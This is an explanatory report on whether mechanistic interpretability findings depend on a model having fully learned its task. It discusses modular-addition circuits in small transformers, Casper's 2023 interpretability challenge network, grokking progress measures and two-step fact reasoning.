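# Whether mechanistic interpretability findings require the model to have fully learned its task

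## What does a circuit analysis claim, and when has a model learned its task?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers look for the parts of a trained network responsible for some behaviour and try to state in human terms the algorithm those parts carry out. Much of the most detailed work concerns very small networks trained on arithmetic, because researchers know every right answer and can compare the recovered algorithm with the rule that generated the data. But training may stop early or stall, leaving a network that follows the rule on most inputs but not all. Whether an explanation of that network's internals is meaningful depends on what the explanation claims.

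### The network and its task

The standard example is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, the inputs 60 and 70 give 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and many later studies start from their setup. The target rule is the function that generates the labels, here (a + b) mod 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so a researcher can list them all.

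The network is a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and an embedding matrix turns each of these symbols into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, and each head computes from the inputs how much weight to give each one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of 512 simple units called neurons, combines that information nonlinearly. Two final matrices convert the result into 113 scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention and the MLP each add their output to a shared running total, the residual stream, which lets researchers split a network's computation into contributions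 from separate parts.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and held out the other 8,940 or so. Held-out accuracy is the share of those unseen pairs that the network answers correctly. Loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer, averaged over pairs. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, whereas loss also depends on the margin. Spreading probability evenly over all 113 candidates gives a loss of 4.73.

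A model has mastered its task when it gives the correct output on every input in a stated domain, including rare and unseen cases. This is a stricter standard than a high score, since 99% accuracy on about 9,000 held-out pairs still leaves about 90 wrong answers. A partly trained model departs from the target rule on some of the domain because training stopped early or stalled. What threshold should count as good enough is a separate question. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed was not partly trained in this sense, as its held-out loss shows. A wrong answer means that the model gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. A single such error would raise the average held-out loss to at least about 0.00008, but the reported average is 0.00000024. The best-known circuit analysis in this literature therefore describes a network that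 got every held-out pair right, and its success does not by itself show how well the method works on a network that makes errors.

Grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, is a rise in held-out accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but held-out accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the data and then climbed to nearly 100%.

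### Addition by rotation

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. The circuit that Nanda and colleagues recovered adds numbers by rotation, like a clock with 113 hours. Adding b to a moves the hand forward b hours from a, and the count restarts at the top, which gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The network stores the hand's position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. It does this at several frequencies, where the frequency k is the number of times the hand goes round as a runs through its 113 values. The steps below use w = 2πk/p, with p = 113.

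1. The embedding maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b to cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices score each candidate c by cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The scores from the different frequencies add up, so that the total for c is a weighted sum of terms cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

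When c is the right answer, the hand makes a whole number of turns at every frequency, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

For example, if p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8 and the right answer is 1. The coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 gives (0.62, 0.78), which are the coordinates of 1, and step 3 gives the following scores.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
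|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The right answer beats its neighbours by a comfortable 0.38, but with p = 113 and one frequency the gap shrinks to 1 − cos(2π/113), about 0.0015. Choosing a different k does not widen it. Because 113 is prime, every frequency gives the candidates the same 113 values in a different order. At k = 14, for instance, the next-highest value is eight places from the right answer, since 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of 113.

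Combining several frequencies does help, because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one differ from frequency to frequency. Nanda and colleagues point out that the candidate eight places away from the correct answer scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. Their main network relied on five key frequencies, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding the cosines with equal weight shows how the gap between the correct answer and its rivals widens, although the trained network weights them somewhat differently.

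| Frequencies in the sum | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

In exact arithmetic, even the top row would answer all 12,769 pairs correctly. Its weakness would appear only in the loss, which for unscaled scores at that one frequency is about 3.96, not far below the 4.73 that comes from spreading probability evenly over all answers. A real network's neurons only approximate the trigonometry, and whatever the network has stored about individual training pairs adds to the same scores. A disturbance of a few thousandths can change the answer when the gap is 0.0015, but not when it is 2.41. A half-formed circuit, with some frequencies still missing or weak, can therefore be the right kind of mechanism and still produce wrong answers.

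McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, put a number on how many frequencies suffice. Suppose a network sums m cosines at randomly drawn frequencies, with modulus n. Their theorem states that if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every rival by more than δm. For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 the bound comes to 5.2, so six random frequencies give a gap above 0.6 at least nine times in ten. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues add that networks can settle on a single frequency, but that this happens rarely and at the edge of the training settings they searched. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) approaches the matter from the experimental side, with ablations on addition modulo 31.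 Networks trained with the common optimiser Adam needed on average their 6.7 strongest input frequencies to recover 95% of their full test accuracy. Fewer than that, and the remaining circuit makes errors that the whole network did not make.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Periodic patterns in a network's weights suggest this algorithm but do not prove that the network depends on it. The usual test is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with a neutral or random value, and seeing what changes. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five key frequencies from the scores, loss rose sharply, while deleting other frequencies did no harm. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with the values that the trigonometric formula predicts, which raised loss by 3% and did not change accuracy. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted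 for 95% of the variation in the scores. Four networks with the same design but different random starting weights passed similar tests, though each had only three or four key frequencies, and these differed between networks.

When they deleted everything from the scores except the components at the key frequencies, loss fell by 70%. This is strong evidence that the circuit can do the task alone, but it also means that the isolated circuit does the task slightly better than the full network. Whether that counts for or against the explanation depends on what one wants to explain.

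Faithfulness here means how closely an explanation or an isolated circuit reproduces the model's own behaviour, including its errors, but usage in the field varies. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often consider a circuit faithful if removing it degrades the behaviour (necessity) and it reproduces the behaviour alone (sufficiency). They also report that researchers commonly judge a circuit by whether it recovers the model's performance on a chosen set of questions. These standards nearly coincide for a network that makes no errors, because a circuit that matches the network's answers also matches the correct ones. They diverge when the network makes errors. If a network trained on modular addition answers 90% of pairs correctly and a circuit isolated from it answers all of them correctly, the circuit describes modular addition very well but describes the network less well, because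 it does not reproduce the network's errors on the other 10%.

### Three claims of different reach

A sentence such as "the transformer adds by rotating around a circle" can be read as any of three claims, and imperfect accuracy affects each one differently.

The narrowest claim is about what one checkpoint computes, a checkpoint being a saved copy of a network's weights at one moment in training. Neel Nanda, interviewed on the podcast AXRP, described the core of the field as asking whether researchers can "take a single model checkpoint and understand it". The checkpoint doesn't need to be good at anything for this. An analyst can explain a broken calculator, and the explanation is correct if it predicts what the calculator displays, including the wrong digits. Low accuracy does change how much there is to explain. The sum of cosines in full strength predicts the right answer for every pair,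 so if a network gets 400 answers wrong, it is a false account of at least those 400 until the analyst adds whatever produced them. Partial accounts are common. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. If the errors fall in the unexplained remainder, a respectable overall figure can hide that the analysis doesn't explain them.

Researchers can spend years studying a checkpoint that makes no errors. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) revisits a publicly released series of checkpoints with the p = 113 setup and measures, mainly at pass 40,000, how the network distorts the circles at its five key frequencies. It then repeats measurements on six independently trained networks, which would be unnecessary if it were making a claim about only the one checkpoint.

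A stronger claim is that the network implements the target rule. Read literally, this covers all 12,769 pairs, so one wrong output refutes it. Researchers can weaken the claim in two ways to fit a partly trained model. They can say that the network follows the rule on a listed set of inputs, which anyone can check by running the network on them. Or they can say that the network contains a circuit that implements the rule, but that other components sometimes outweigh it. To support this second version, they need to use ablation to show that the isolated circuit gives the right answers on the pairs where the whole network fails. This is possible because a network can contain both a generalising circuit, which computes the rule, and a memorising circuit, which stores individual training answers.

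Perfect accuracy does not show which algorithm a model uses. A lookup table with 12,769 entries would compute (a + b) mod 113 correctly for every input without using cosines. An algorithm based on rotations would give the same outputs, so only internal evidence can distinguish the two.

The broadest claim is about how networks in general solve such tasks. The evidence for it comes from trained networks rather than input pairs, so a single network is weak evidence even if it has mastered the task. McCracken and colleagues recount that one group extended the rotation algorithm from modular addition to a whole family of mathematical operations, including the composition of permutations, but another group then trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. In modular addition itself, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes in the attention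 mechanism led networks to a second algorithm, which they named the "pizza", calling Nanda's version the "clock". In the clock, attention multiplies coordinates so that the result stays on the circle, whereas in the pizza the network adds the coordinates of a and b, and the result lands inside the circle.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the shape each group's combined activity traces over all inputs. Both networks gave the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their argument depends on a model of what individual neurons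 compute, which they and McCracken and colleagues support with measurements across many networks. If they are right, step 2 above would need a different description for the original checkpoint too, although the final scores would still be approximately a sum of cosines. None of these disagreements depended on how accurate the networks were.

Multiplication modulo 113 gives a further reason not to treat accuracy as the main obstacle to interpreting a network. Networks learn the task successfully, yet earlier analyses found activity spread over all frequencies and no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of analysis. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed base, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. (Modulo 7 with base 3, the numbers 3 and 5 are 3¹ and 3⁵, and their product is 3⁶, which is 1.) When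 the frequencies were defined over exponents, the network's representation became sparse and the algorithm reduced to addition.

Imperfect accuracy affects the general claim because researchers must decide which networks to include. A study that includes networks whose training was cut short may mistake a passing stage for a typical solution, while one that excludes them has evidence only about networks that succeed and should limit its claims to them. The more careful recent papers do this. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026), which followed small transformers through grokking and tested its account on further networks and tasks, states that residual effects and a failed prediction across different primes rule out a "universal architecture law". *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) separates the "reverse" question of which circuit a trained network implements from the "forward" question of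 why training on this data should produce that circuit. No inventory of finished circuits can answer the forward question. The paper notes that cosines can represent modular addition, but this does not imply that training must find them.

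## What was found inside a transformer that was 97% accurate?

Modular addition is unusually well suited to reverse-engineering because researchers know the rule beforehand and networks can master it. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a public challenge without either advantage. He made up a rule, trained a small transformer on it, and released the network but kept the rule secret. Contestants had to recover a short program for the rule and explain how the network produced its answers. In his retrospective on the contest, *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper argued that researchers had too often chosen tasks and models that their methods were likely to handle.

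The network took two numbers x and y between 0 and 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper adapted Nanda's code, trained the network on half of the 12,769 pairs, and reported 97.27% accuracy on the other half, or about 175 wrong answers. He assumed that the network got every training pair right, so the true figure may be slightly higher. He also published a picture of the correct label and the network's label for every pair, but contestants could not see the program that generated the correct labels.

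Casper anticipated the objection that nobody could find the rule inside a network that never converged on the rule's behaviour. He replied that this was largely the point, because the models engineers work with rarely learn a neat program either.

### The secret rule

Casper published the rule after the contest. It builds up a score z, starting from 0.

1. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
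3. Take the whole-number part of x^1.5, find its remainder on division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

When x = 30, the whole-number part of x^1.5 is 164, which leaves remainder 4, so step 3 contributes −1. With y = 10, step 1 adds nothing and step 2 subtracts 2, so z = −3 and the answer is 0. With y = 40, steps 1 and 2 both apply, so z = 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and the answer is 1. The answer changes between y = 20 and y = 21.

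If each value of x is a row of the grid, step 3 makes the same contribution across the whole row, which produces irregular horizontal bars. The other conditions add two curves and a slanted straight line across the bars, and the label changes at most twice along any row.

Applying the rule to every pair gives two baselines for the scores below. Always answering 0 is right for about 57% of pairs. A table with one answer per row, which ignores y, is right for about 85%.

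### Two filters and an AND

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on the challenge at a hackathon. Heimersheim, writing as StefanHex (2023), published their solution in May as *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. The network had one layer, with eight attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, and they measured its accuracy over the whole grid at 98.6%.

The researchers first simplified the attention by replacing the weights each head gives to x and y with their averages over all pairs. The altered network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly and gave the same label as the original network on 92.9%. They took this to mean that attention did little of interest, and mainly analysed the altered network.

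With attention fixed, the residual stream at the last position is the sum of a constant, a term that depends only on x, and a term that depends only on y. The stream has 128 dimensions, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that two directions within it, which they called α and β, nearly determined the answer. Along either direction, a pair's position is a sum a(x) + b(y), where a and b are fixed lists of numbers. Each direction acts as a filter that a pair passes if its sum is on the right side of a threshold.

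Such a filter can store a cut-off for every row. If b(y) rises steadily with y, then a(x) + b(y) exceeds the threshold from some value of y onwards, and a(x) determines that value. The lists in the real network are jagged, though the β filter tends to favour large values of y.

The network computes a logical AND, answering 1 only when a pair passes both filters. On a plot with α and β as axes, the pairs labelled 1 occupy one corner. The final matrix can only separate the answers with a straight line, which can't isolate a corner, so the MLP first transforms the points to make one line enough. Drawing the two thresholds directly on the plot for the intact network reproduced 97.4% of its labels, so most of the sorting happens before the MLP.

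Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then calculated every pair's position on the two filters from the network's weights and the averaged attention. They took the two directions and the thresholds from their earlier plots of the network's internal activity. The combined mask agreed with the fixed-attention network on 97.9% of pairs but with the intact network on only 91.5%. Most of the disagreement with the intact network comes from the initial step of fixing attention. The mask, which consists of four lists of 113 numbers and two thresholds, still does appreciably better than the 85% achievable with one answer per row.

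### What the resampling tests measured

They tested this account with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps internal values between inputs whenever the hypothesis implies the swap should not matter. If only α and β matter, the other 126 directions can take their values from random pairs. If only the side of the threshold matters, any two values on the same side are interchangeable. And if a pair fails one filter, its value on the other can be anything.

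| Values swapped at random | Intact network | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| All directions except two | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| All directions except three | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| All except two, plus values on the same side of a threshold | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| Every swap that the hypothesis allows | 94.1% | 88.8% |

Only the bottom row tests the whole hypothesis, and in that test the network keeps about 94% of its performance. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe performance in two different ways. In their summary, they define it as the share of labels that match the intact network's. Above the intact network's results, they write that they scored against the correct labels and expected a maximum of 98.6%, yet one of those results is 99.3%.

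Swapping values could in principle raise accuracy above the network's 98.6%, but reaching 99.3% would mean correcting about half of its errors, a striking result that the paper doesn't mention. The paper also gives 92.9% as the maximum with fixed attention, but that is the fixed-attention network's agreement with the intact one, and its accuracy on the correct labels is 92.7%. Both figures make sense if everything was scored against the intact network's labels, so the summary is probably right.

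The difference matters because only agreement with the network's own labels measures faithfulness. If the paper scored that agreement, the intact network would score 100%, so the account misses 5.9% of the network's labels, or about 750 pairs, rather than the roughly 4% the paper quotes.

Even a clearly defined score of this kind would reveal little about the network's mistakes, since an explanation could miss all of them and still match the network on 98.6% of the grid. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did check which pairs the fixed-attention network gets wrong and found, as they had predicted, that these lie close to a filter's threshold. They didn't consider this conclusive, and most of that network's roughly 930 errors come from their own simplification of the attention.

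### Had the network learned the rule?

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had not learned the original rule. In their view, it had memorised most of its training labels in compressed form and labelled most of the remaining pairs by interpolating from the labels of nearby pairs. They argued that trying to read the rule from the weights would therefore be hopeless.

A rough calculation shows that interpolation could explain the accuracy. Suppose a program stores the training pairs and gives every other pair the label of the nearest stored pair in its row. It makes mistakes only near the points where a row changes label. With a random half of the grid stored, it makes on average about two-thirds of an error per change, and Casper's rule produces about 90 changes. That comes to about 60 errors on nearly 6,400 held-out pairs, or 99% accuracy. The program would be more accurate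 than the network without computing any square roots or remainders, so 97% held-out accuracy on this task is no evidence that the network learned the rule.

The calculation shows that held-out accuracy means different things for different tasks, though it doesn't show that the network interpolates in this particular way. Neighbours in a row nearly always share a label in Casper's task, so copying a neighbour's answer usually works, whereas it always fails in modular addition because the label changes at every step along a row.

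Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard the missing rule as a failure of interpretability, because they had set out to learn what the network was doing and could explain most of it. They also didn't expect the original rule to improve their predictions of the network's behaviour. This is doubtful for the labels the network gives to ordinary inputs, since the rule matches 98.6% of them and their combined mask matches 91.5%. The filters help predict other things, such as the effect of changing the residual stream. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn added random vectors to it, their thresholds predicted the new labels for small changes but not for large ones.

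Casper accepted and praised the solution, but declared the challenge solved with an asterisk because he had asked for a program and hadn't received one. He agreed that this wasn't a general defeat for the field, but he thought it counted against a common hope that neural networks learn programs underneath. If networks mostly interpolate, researchers should not expect to find the kind of algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. He also saw a problem for "microscope AI", the proposal to learn about a subject by studying a model trained on it, because someone could understand this network very well and still learn little about the rule behind its data.

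Heimersheim and Hobbhahn disagree with Casper about which claim is worth making. They explain what one checkpoint computes, and their explanation can be correct even though the network makes errors. Casper wanted the target rule, and a network that has not learned the rule may not contain it. However, one network trained on a deliberately awkward rule is weak evidence for his broader view that networks interpolate.

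Later contests have had different goals. Entrants in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series on small networks, reverse-engineer the algorithm the model has learned. Alejandro Acelas designed three challenges in which entrants submit either a labelling function or a file of model weights, depending on the challenge, for automatic scoring on a held-out test set.

### A less accurate network whose rule was recoverable

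The missing 3% probably doesn't explain the outcome, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered the rule from a less accurate network in a companion challenge that Casper had also set. That network, a small image classifier, scored 95.58% on held-out pictures of handwritten digits. Casper had labelled the pictures by their distance from one image, adding up the differences in brightness over all pixels. Pictures at a small or large distance got a 1, and those in between got a 0.

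Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 neurons that responded to pictures resembling this image and 31 that responded to pictures resembling its negative. Strong activity in either group produced a 1. They stated the rule as a band of similarity scores. To score a picture, they subtracted mid-grey from the image, multiplied the result by the picture pixel by pixel, and added up the products. For an image made only of black and white pixels, this score ranks pictures in exactly the reverse order of Casper's distance, so the two descriptions agree, and Casper confirmed the answer.

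The comparison is imperfect because Casper had given contestants the image as a hint, which he later regretted, and one person used it to find the rule just by experimenting with the network's outputs. But the case shows that a network can get more than 4% of held-out inputs wrong and still have an internal mechanism that closely follows the target rule. It helped that the rule depended on a single quantity, which the network could compute approximately and compare with two thresholds, whereas the transformer's rule combined several unrelated conditions.

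### Errors near the curves

Casper's one specific criticism of the transformer solution was that nobody had explained why the network reproduced the irregular horizontal bars very well but made its mistakes near the curved boundaries.

The form of the rule suggests part of an answer. The bars come from step 3, which depends on x alone, so the network can store one adjustment for each of the 113 values of x in its embedding. Each value appears in about 56 training pairs, so the network can learn the adjustments without learning the formula. The position of a curve within a row depends on both x and y, and only the few training pairs close to the curve show exactly where it lies. Any method that fills in gaps from nearby pairs will therefore concentrate its errors near the curve. But the same reasoning predicts errors along the slanted straight boundary, and Casper's criticism doesn't mention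 any there, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

Later in 2023, an independent analyst studied the same weights in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. The analyst found no errors in rows with a single label, some in rows that change label once, and generally more in rows that change twice. A simple classifier recovered x from the residual stream after attention every time, but y only 78% of the time. The analyst's working explanation is that attention passes on x in full but y only noisily, so the network can determine which pattern a row follows but not exactly where the label changes.

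This gives attention a larger role than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did, since they had expected its variation to be basically random noise. When the analyst again fixed the heads at their averages but left two of the eight free to vary, agreement with the intact network rose from 92.9% to 98.9%. This shows that the intact network depends on those two heads, but not that they do anything useful. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had suggested that the rest of the network might have adapted to fluctuations in attention during training, in which case restoring the fluctuations would also restore the intact network's labels. They predicted that a network trained with fixed attention from the start would do almost as well. Training one would help to decide whether the heads are useful or the rest of the network only adapted to them, but neither analysis includes that experiment.

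The analyst also disputed that the network lacks a coherent algorithm, and described one in which groups of neurons push a whole row, or its left or right part, towards one label. Four hand-picked neurons, one from each main group, matched the intact network's labels on 98.7% of pairs with the rest of the MLP switched off. This is a closer match than the two filters achieve, but much of what needs explaining is why each neuron responds to the pairs it does, and the evidence on that is rough trends in the weights.

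The two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest, since in both the network stores something about each row and estimates where the row's label changes. The analyst later made a similar point, that the network might have a definite algorithm for colouring rows and use interpolation only to place the cut-offs. The analyst also noted that if the filter account is nevertheless wrong, causal scrubbing failed to expose the error.

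### Whether more training would have helped

The analyst suspected that more training and more data would smooth the jagged lists of numbers into curves matching the rule's boundaries, and suggested training the same network for longer, in smaller batches or on the whole grid, as a next step. The published analyses don't include this further training, so they can't show whether the network had permanently stopped improving or would eventually have learned the rule. Other experiments on longer training can't answer that question either, because interpolation works so much better on Casper's task than on modular addition.

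The analyst set the weights of a similar transformer by hand and showed that it can give the right answer on every pair, so the design does not prevent perfect accuracy. But the hand-built network used a mechanism much like the row-colouring one, so analysing it would reveal row patterns and cut-offs rather than Casper's formula.

A comparison network trained to get every pair right would separate the effect of incomplete learning from that of an awkward rule. Some of the program would still be unrecoverable. For example, the 5.5 in step 4 could be any number from 5 up to but not including 6 without changing any labels, so a network trained on those labels contains no evidence of which number Casper chose.

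## Does the circuit exist before held-out accuracy rises, and does it change afterwards?

The analyses of Casper's transformer describe the network at one point in training. Researchers who save checkpoints throughout a run can look for a working circuit while the network still gets most held-out inputs wrong, then check whether the network uses the same circuit at the end. Nanda and colleagues looked for such an early circuit in a network trained on modular addition. The finished network adds by rotation at five key frequencies.

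### Restricted and excluded loss

They trained for 40,000 passes, updating the weights once per pass using all of the roughly 3,830 training pairs. Their optimiser, AdamW, is a version of Adam with weight decay, which with their settings shrank every weight by 0.1% at each update. A weight that doesn't help fit the data therefore loses almost two-thirds of its size in 1,000 passes. As a result, among solutions that fit the training data equally well, training favours those with smaller weights.

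Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures, which track a circuit as it forms during training. To compute each one, they first rewrote the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except a constant and those at the five key frequencies. If a circuit already works but other parts of the network outweigh its output, restricted loss will be low while ordinary held-out loss is high.

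Excluded loss is measured after the opposite deletion, which removes the waves at the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues measured it on the training pairs, which a network can get right by either computing the answer or memorizing it. They expected memorized answers to be spread across all the waves, so removing a few would raise the loss only slightly. If the network uses the rotation circuit to produce its training answers, the same deletion should raise the loss sharply.

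### Three phases of training

The two measures began to change thousands of passes before held-out accuracy did, and Nanda and colleagues used them to divide training into three phases.

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Held-out loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
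| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

During circuit formation, training and held-out loss both stay flat for 8,000 passes, while the network's answers on the training pairs depend more and more on the key frequencies. The sum of the squared weights falls over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. Nanda and colleagues' tentative explanation is that storing answers takes more weight as the number of training pairs grows, whereas the rotation circuit needs the same amount for any number of pairs. Once the circuit can produce the answers, the network can drop its stored ones and keep its training loss low with smaller weights.

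On this account, held-out accuracy jumps because cleanup removes the components that hold the stored answers. Those answers are no use on held-out pairs, but the components still add to the scores there and interfere with the circuit's answer. Once they are gone, the circuit's answer scores highest.

The circuit forms gradually, with no particular pass at which it comes into existence. Restricted loss keeps falling through cleanup, and its curve bends at about the point where grokking begins. The strength of each of the five cosine terms in the scores also grows gradually. At pass 9,000 the network contains a circuit of the right kind, but that circuit is still getting stronger. These results support a weaker claim than Nanda and colleagues' statement that the circuit is formed "well before" grokking.

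The circuit's gradual growth is evidence against the idea that training is a random search that eventually finds the solution. Nanda and colleagues think it more likely that the random starting weights contain rough pieces of many possible circuits and that training strengthens the useful ones, though they present this as speculation.

The four networks with other starting weights went through the same phases. All had finished memorising by about pass 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times. Other runs show that networks with poor held-out accuracy don't always have a hidden circuit. Without weight decay, the network never grokked and excluded loss didn't rise, which suggests that no circuit was forming. With 60% or more of the pairs in the training set, networks generalised immediately, so there was no long period in which a circuit could stay hidden.

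### Could a lookup table give the same readings?

Deleting waves might itself make it look as if there is a circuit. The restricted measure fits each wave it keeps to all 12,769 pairs, which carries information from training pairs over to held-out ones.

An idealised lookup table that involves no rotation could score the right answer 20 points above its rivals on every training pair, and score all candidates equally on every held-out pair. For any given sum, the table would store the right answer for about 34 of the 113 pairs that share it. Keeping only the waves at the key frequencies spreads those stored answers to the other 79. A calculation for this table gives more than 95% accuracy on held-out pairs after the other waves are deleted, although the full table is at chance on them.

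Nanda and colleagues report that keeping only the key frequencies improves accuracy during training. The lookup table shows that this would be weak evidence of a circuit on its own.

The two losses are more reliable. The table's scores after the deletion are so small that its restricted loss is about 4.2, close to the 4.73 of pure guessing. Its excluded loss stays below one millionth because only about half a point of its 20-point lead lies in the key frequencies. The real network's excluded loss rose during circuit formation, whereas the table's could not. In the four additional networks, removing the key frequencies at the end of training raised held-out loss to between 6.5 and 11, worse than guessing. The rise in excluded loss is therefore the best evidence that the network had begun to use rotation before its held-out answers improved.

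### What the finished network contributed

Calculating either loss at pass 5,000 requires knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the fully trained network. Their successful analysis of partly trained checkpoints therefore relied on a fully trained one.

Using the finished network to choose which waves to delete does not make the result circular, because that choice did not determine how deleting them would affect an earlier checkpoint. Excluded loss could have stayed low until pass 9,400 and then risen sharply with accuracy, which would have refuted the claim of gradual formation. However, the measures only detect frequencies that the finished network still uses. If the network relied for a while on a sixth frequency and later dropped it, that frequency would count as noise in restricted loss.

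Nanda and colleagues also tried a variant that needs less hindsight, in which they removed each of the 56 distinct frequencies in turn and took the highest resulting loss. They report broadly similar curves. A researcher could do this at pass 5,000 without seeing the later network, but they would need to suspect that the network uses periodic functions of its inputs, and the evidence for that came from the trained network's weights and activity.

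Identifying the rule from early checkpoints alone would be a much harder test. Nanda and colleagues didn't attempt it, and neither did the three other studies discussed below. A network that has memorised its training set gives about 3,830 correct sums, so an analyst could guess modular addition from its outputs alone. The analyst would therefore have to show that the network had begun to compute the rule on pairs it still gets wrong.

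Even with the right measures, you can't tell from an early checkpoint when held-out accuracy will rise. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general threshold for predicting the transition.

### Two-step reasoning with and without grokking

Modular addition has one circuit and one rule. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a network must combine two stored facts. For example, if the network has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the bridge between the two facts.

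The artificial dataset had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in all. The transformers trained on every individual fact, but the two-step training questions left out 2,000 of them. Training included about 18 two-step questions for each of the other facts. The test used two-step questions built from the 2,000 omitted facts.

The transformers used the same weights in every layer. In an ordinary transformer, the early layers retrieve Michelle, but the later layers may not store the facts about her in a form they can use. Sharing weights gives the later layers access to the facts stored in the early ones.

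He and colleagues looked for the bridge with the logit lens, a method that converts a network's intermediate states into output scores to see which entity they resemble. They describe three stages in a run that grokked:

1. By about 100,000 steps, the network had learned its training questions.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the correct bridge consistently in its middle layers on the test questions.
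3. It then learned to use the bridge to produce the final answer, and this became stable only after a million steps.

In the two-step task too, part of the mechanism was in place long before held-out accuracy reached its final level, but the delay seems to have a different cause. In modular addition, the network already had a circuit that could do the task, but stored answers outweighed the circuit's output. In the two-step task, the network could find the bridge but could not yet reliably take the second step, so the circuit was still incomplete.

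He and colleagues then trained a comparison network with extra two-step questions, each combining one reserved fact with one ordinary fact. Training still excluded the test questions, which combine two reserved facts. Within 300,000 training steps, the correct bridge appeared in the middle layers for every test question the network answered correctly. They conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same path. They think this path forms early for facts that appear in many two-step questions, and that grokking slowly brings the remaining facts into it.

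The comparison network had better training data and succeeded sooner, so despite its label, "non-grokked", it is not a partly trained model in this report's sense. The study does not show that the first network had the same complete path 300,000 steps into training, and the study's timeline suggests that it did not.

"Same path" also means only that the bridge appears in the middle layers of both networks, which could still use it differently. The decoded states don't prove that the answers depend on the bridge, because He and colleagues report no ablation.

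Their experiments with new facts are better evidence that the two networks work alike. They trained each network further on 2,000 new facts mixed with 8,000 old ones. Both networks could then often find the bridge and complete the second step immediately if the new fact came first in a two-step question. When it came second, they found the bridge but failed to answer. The networks would be unlikely to share this weakness if they worked in different ways.

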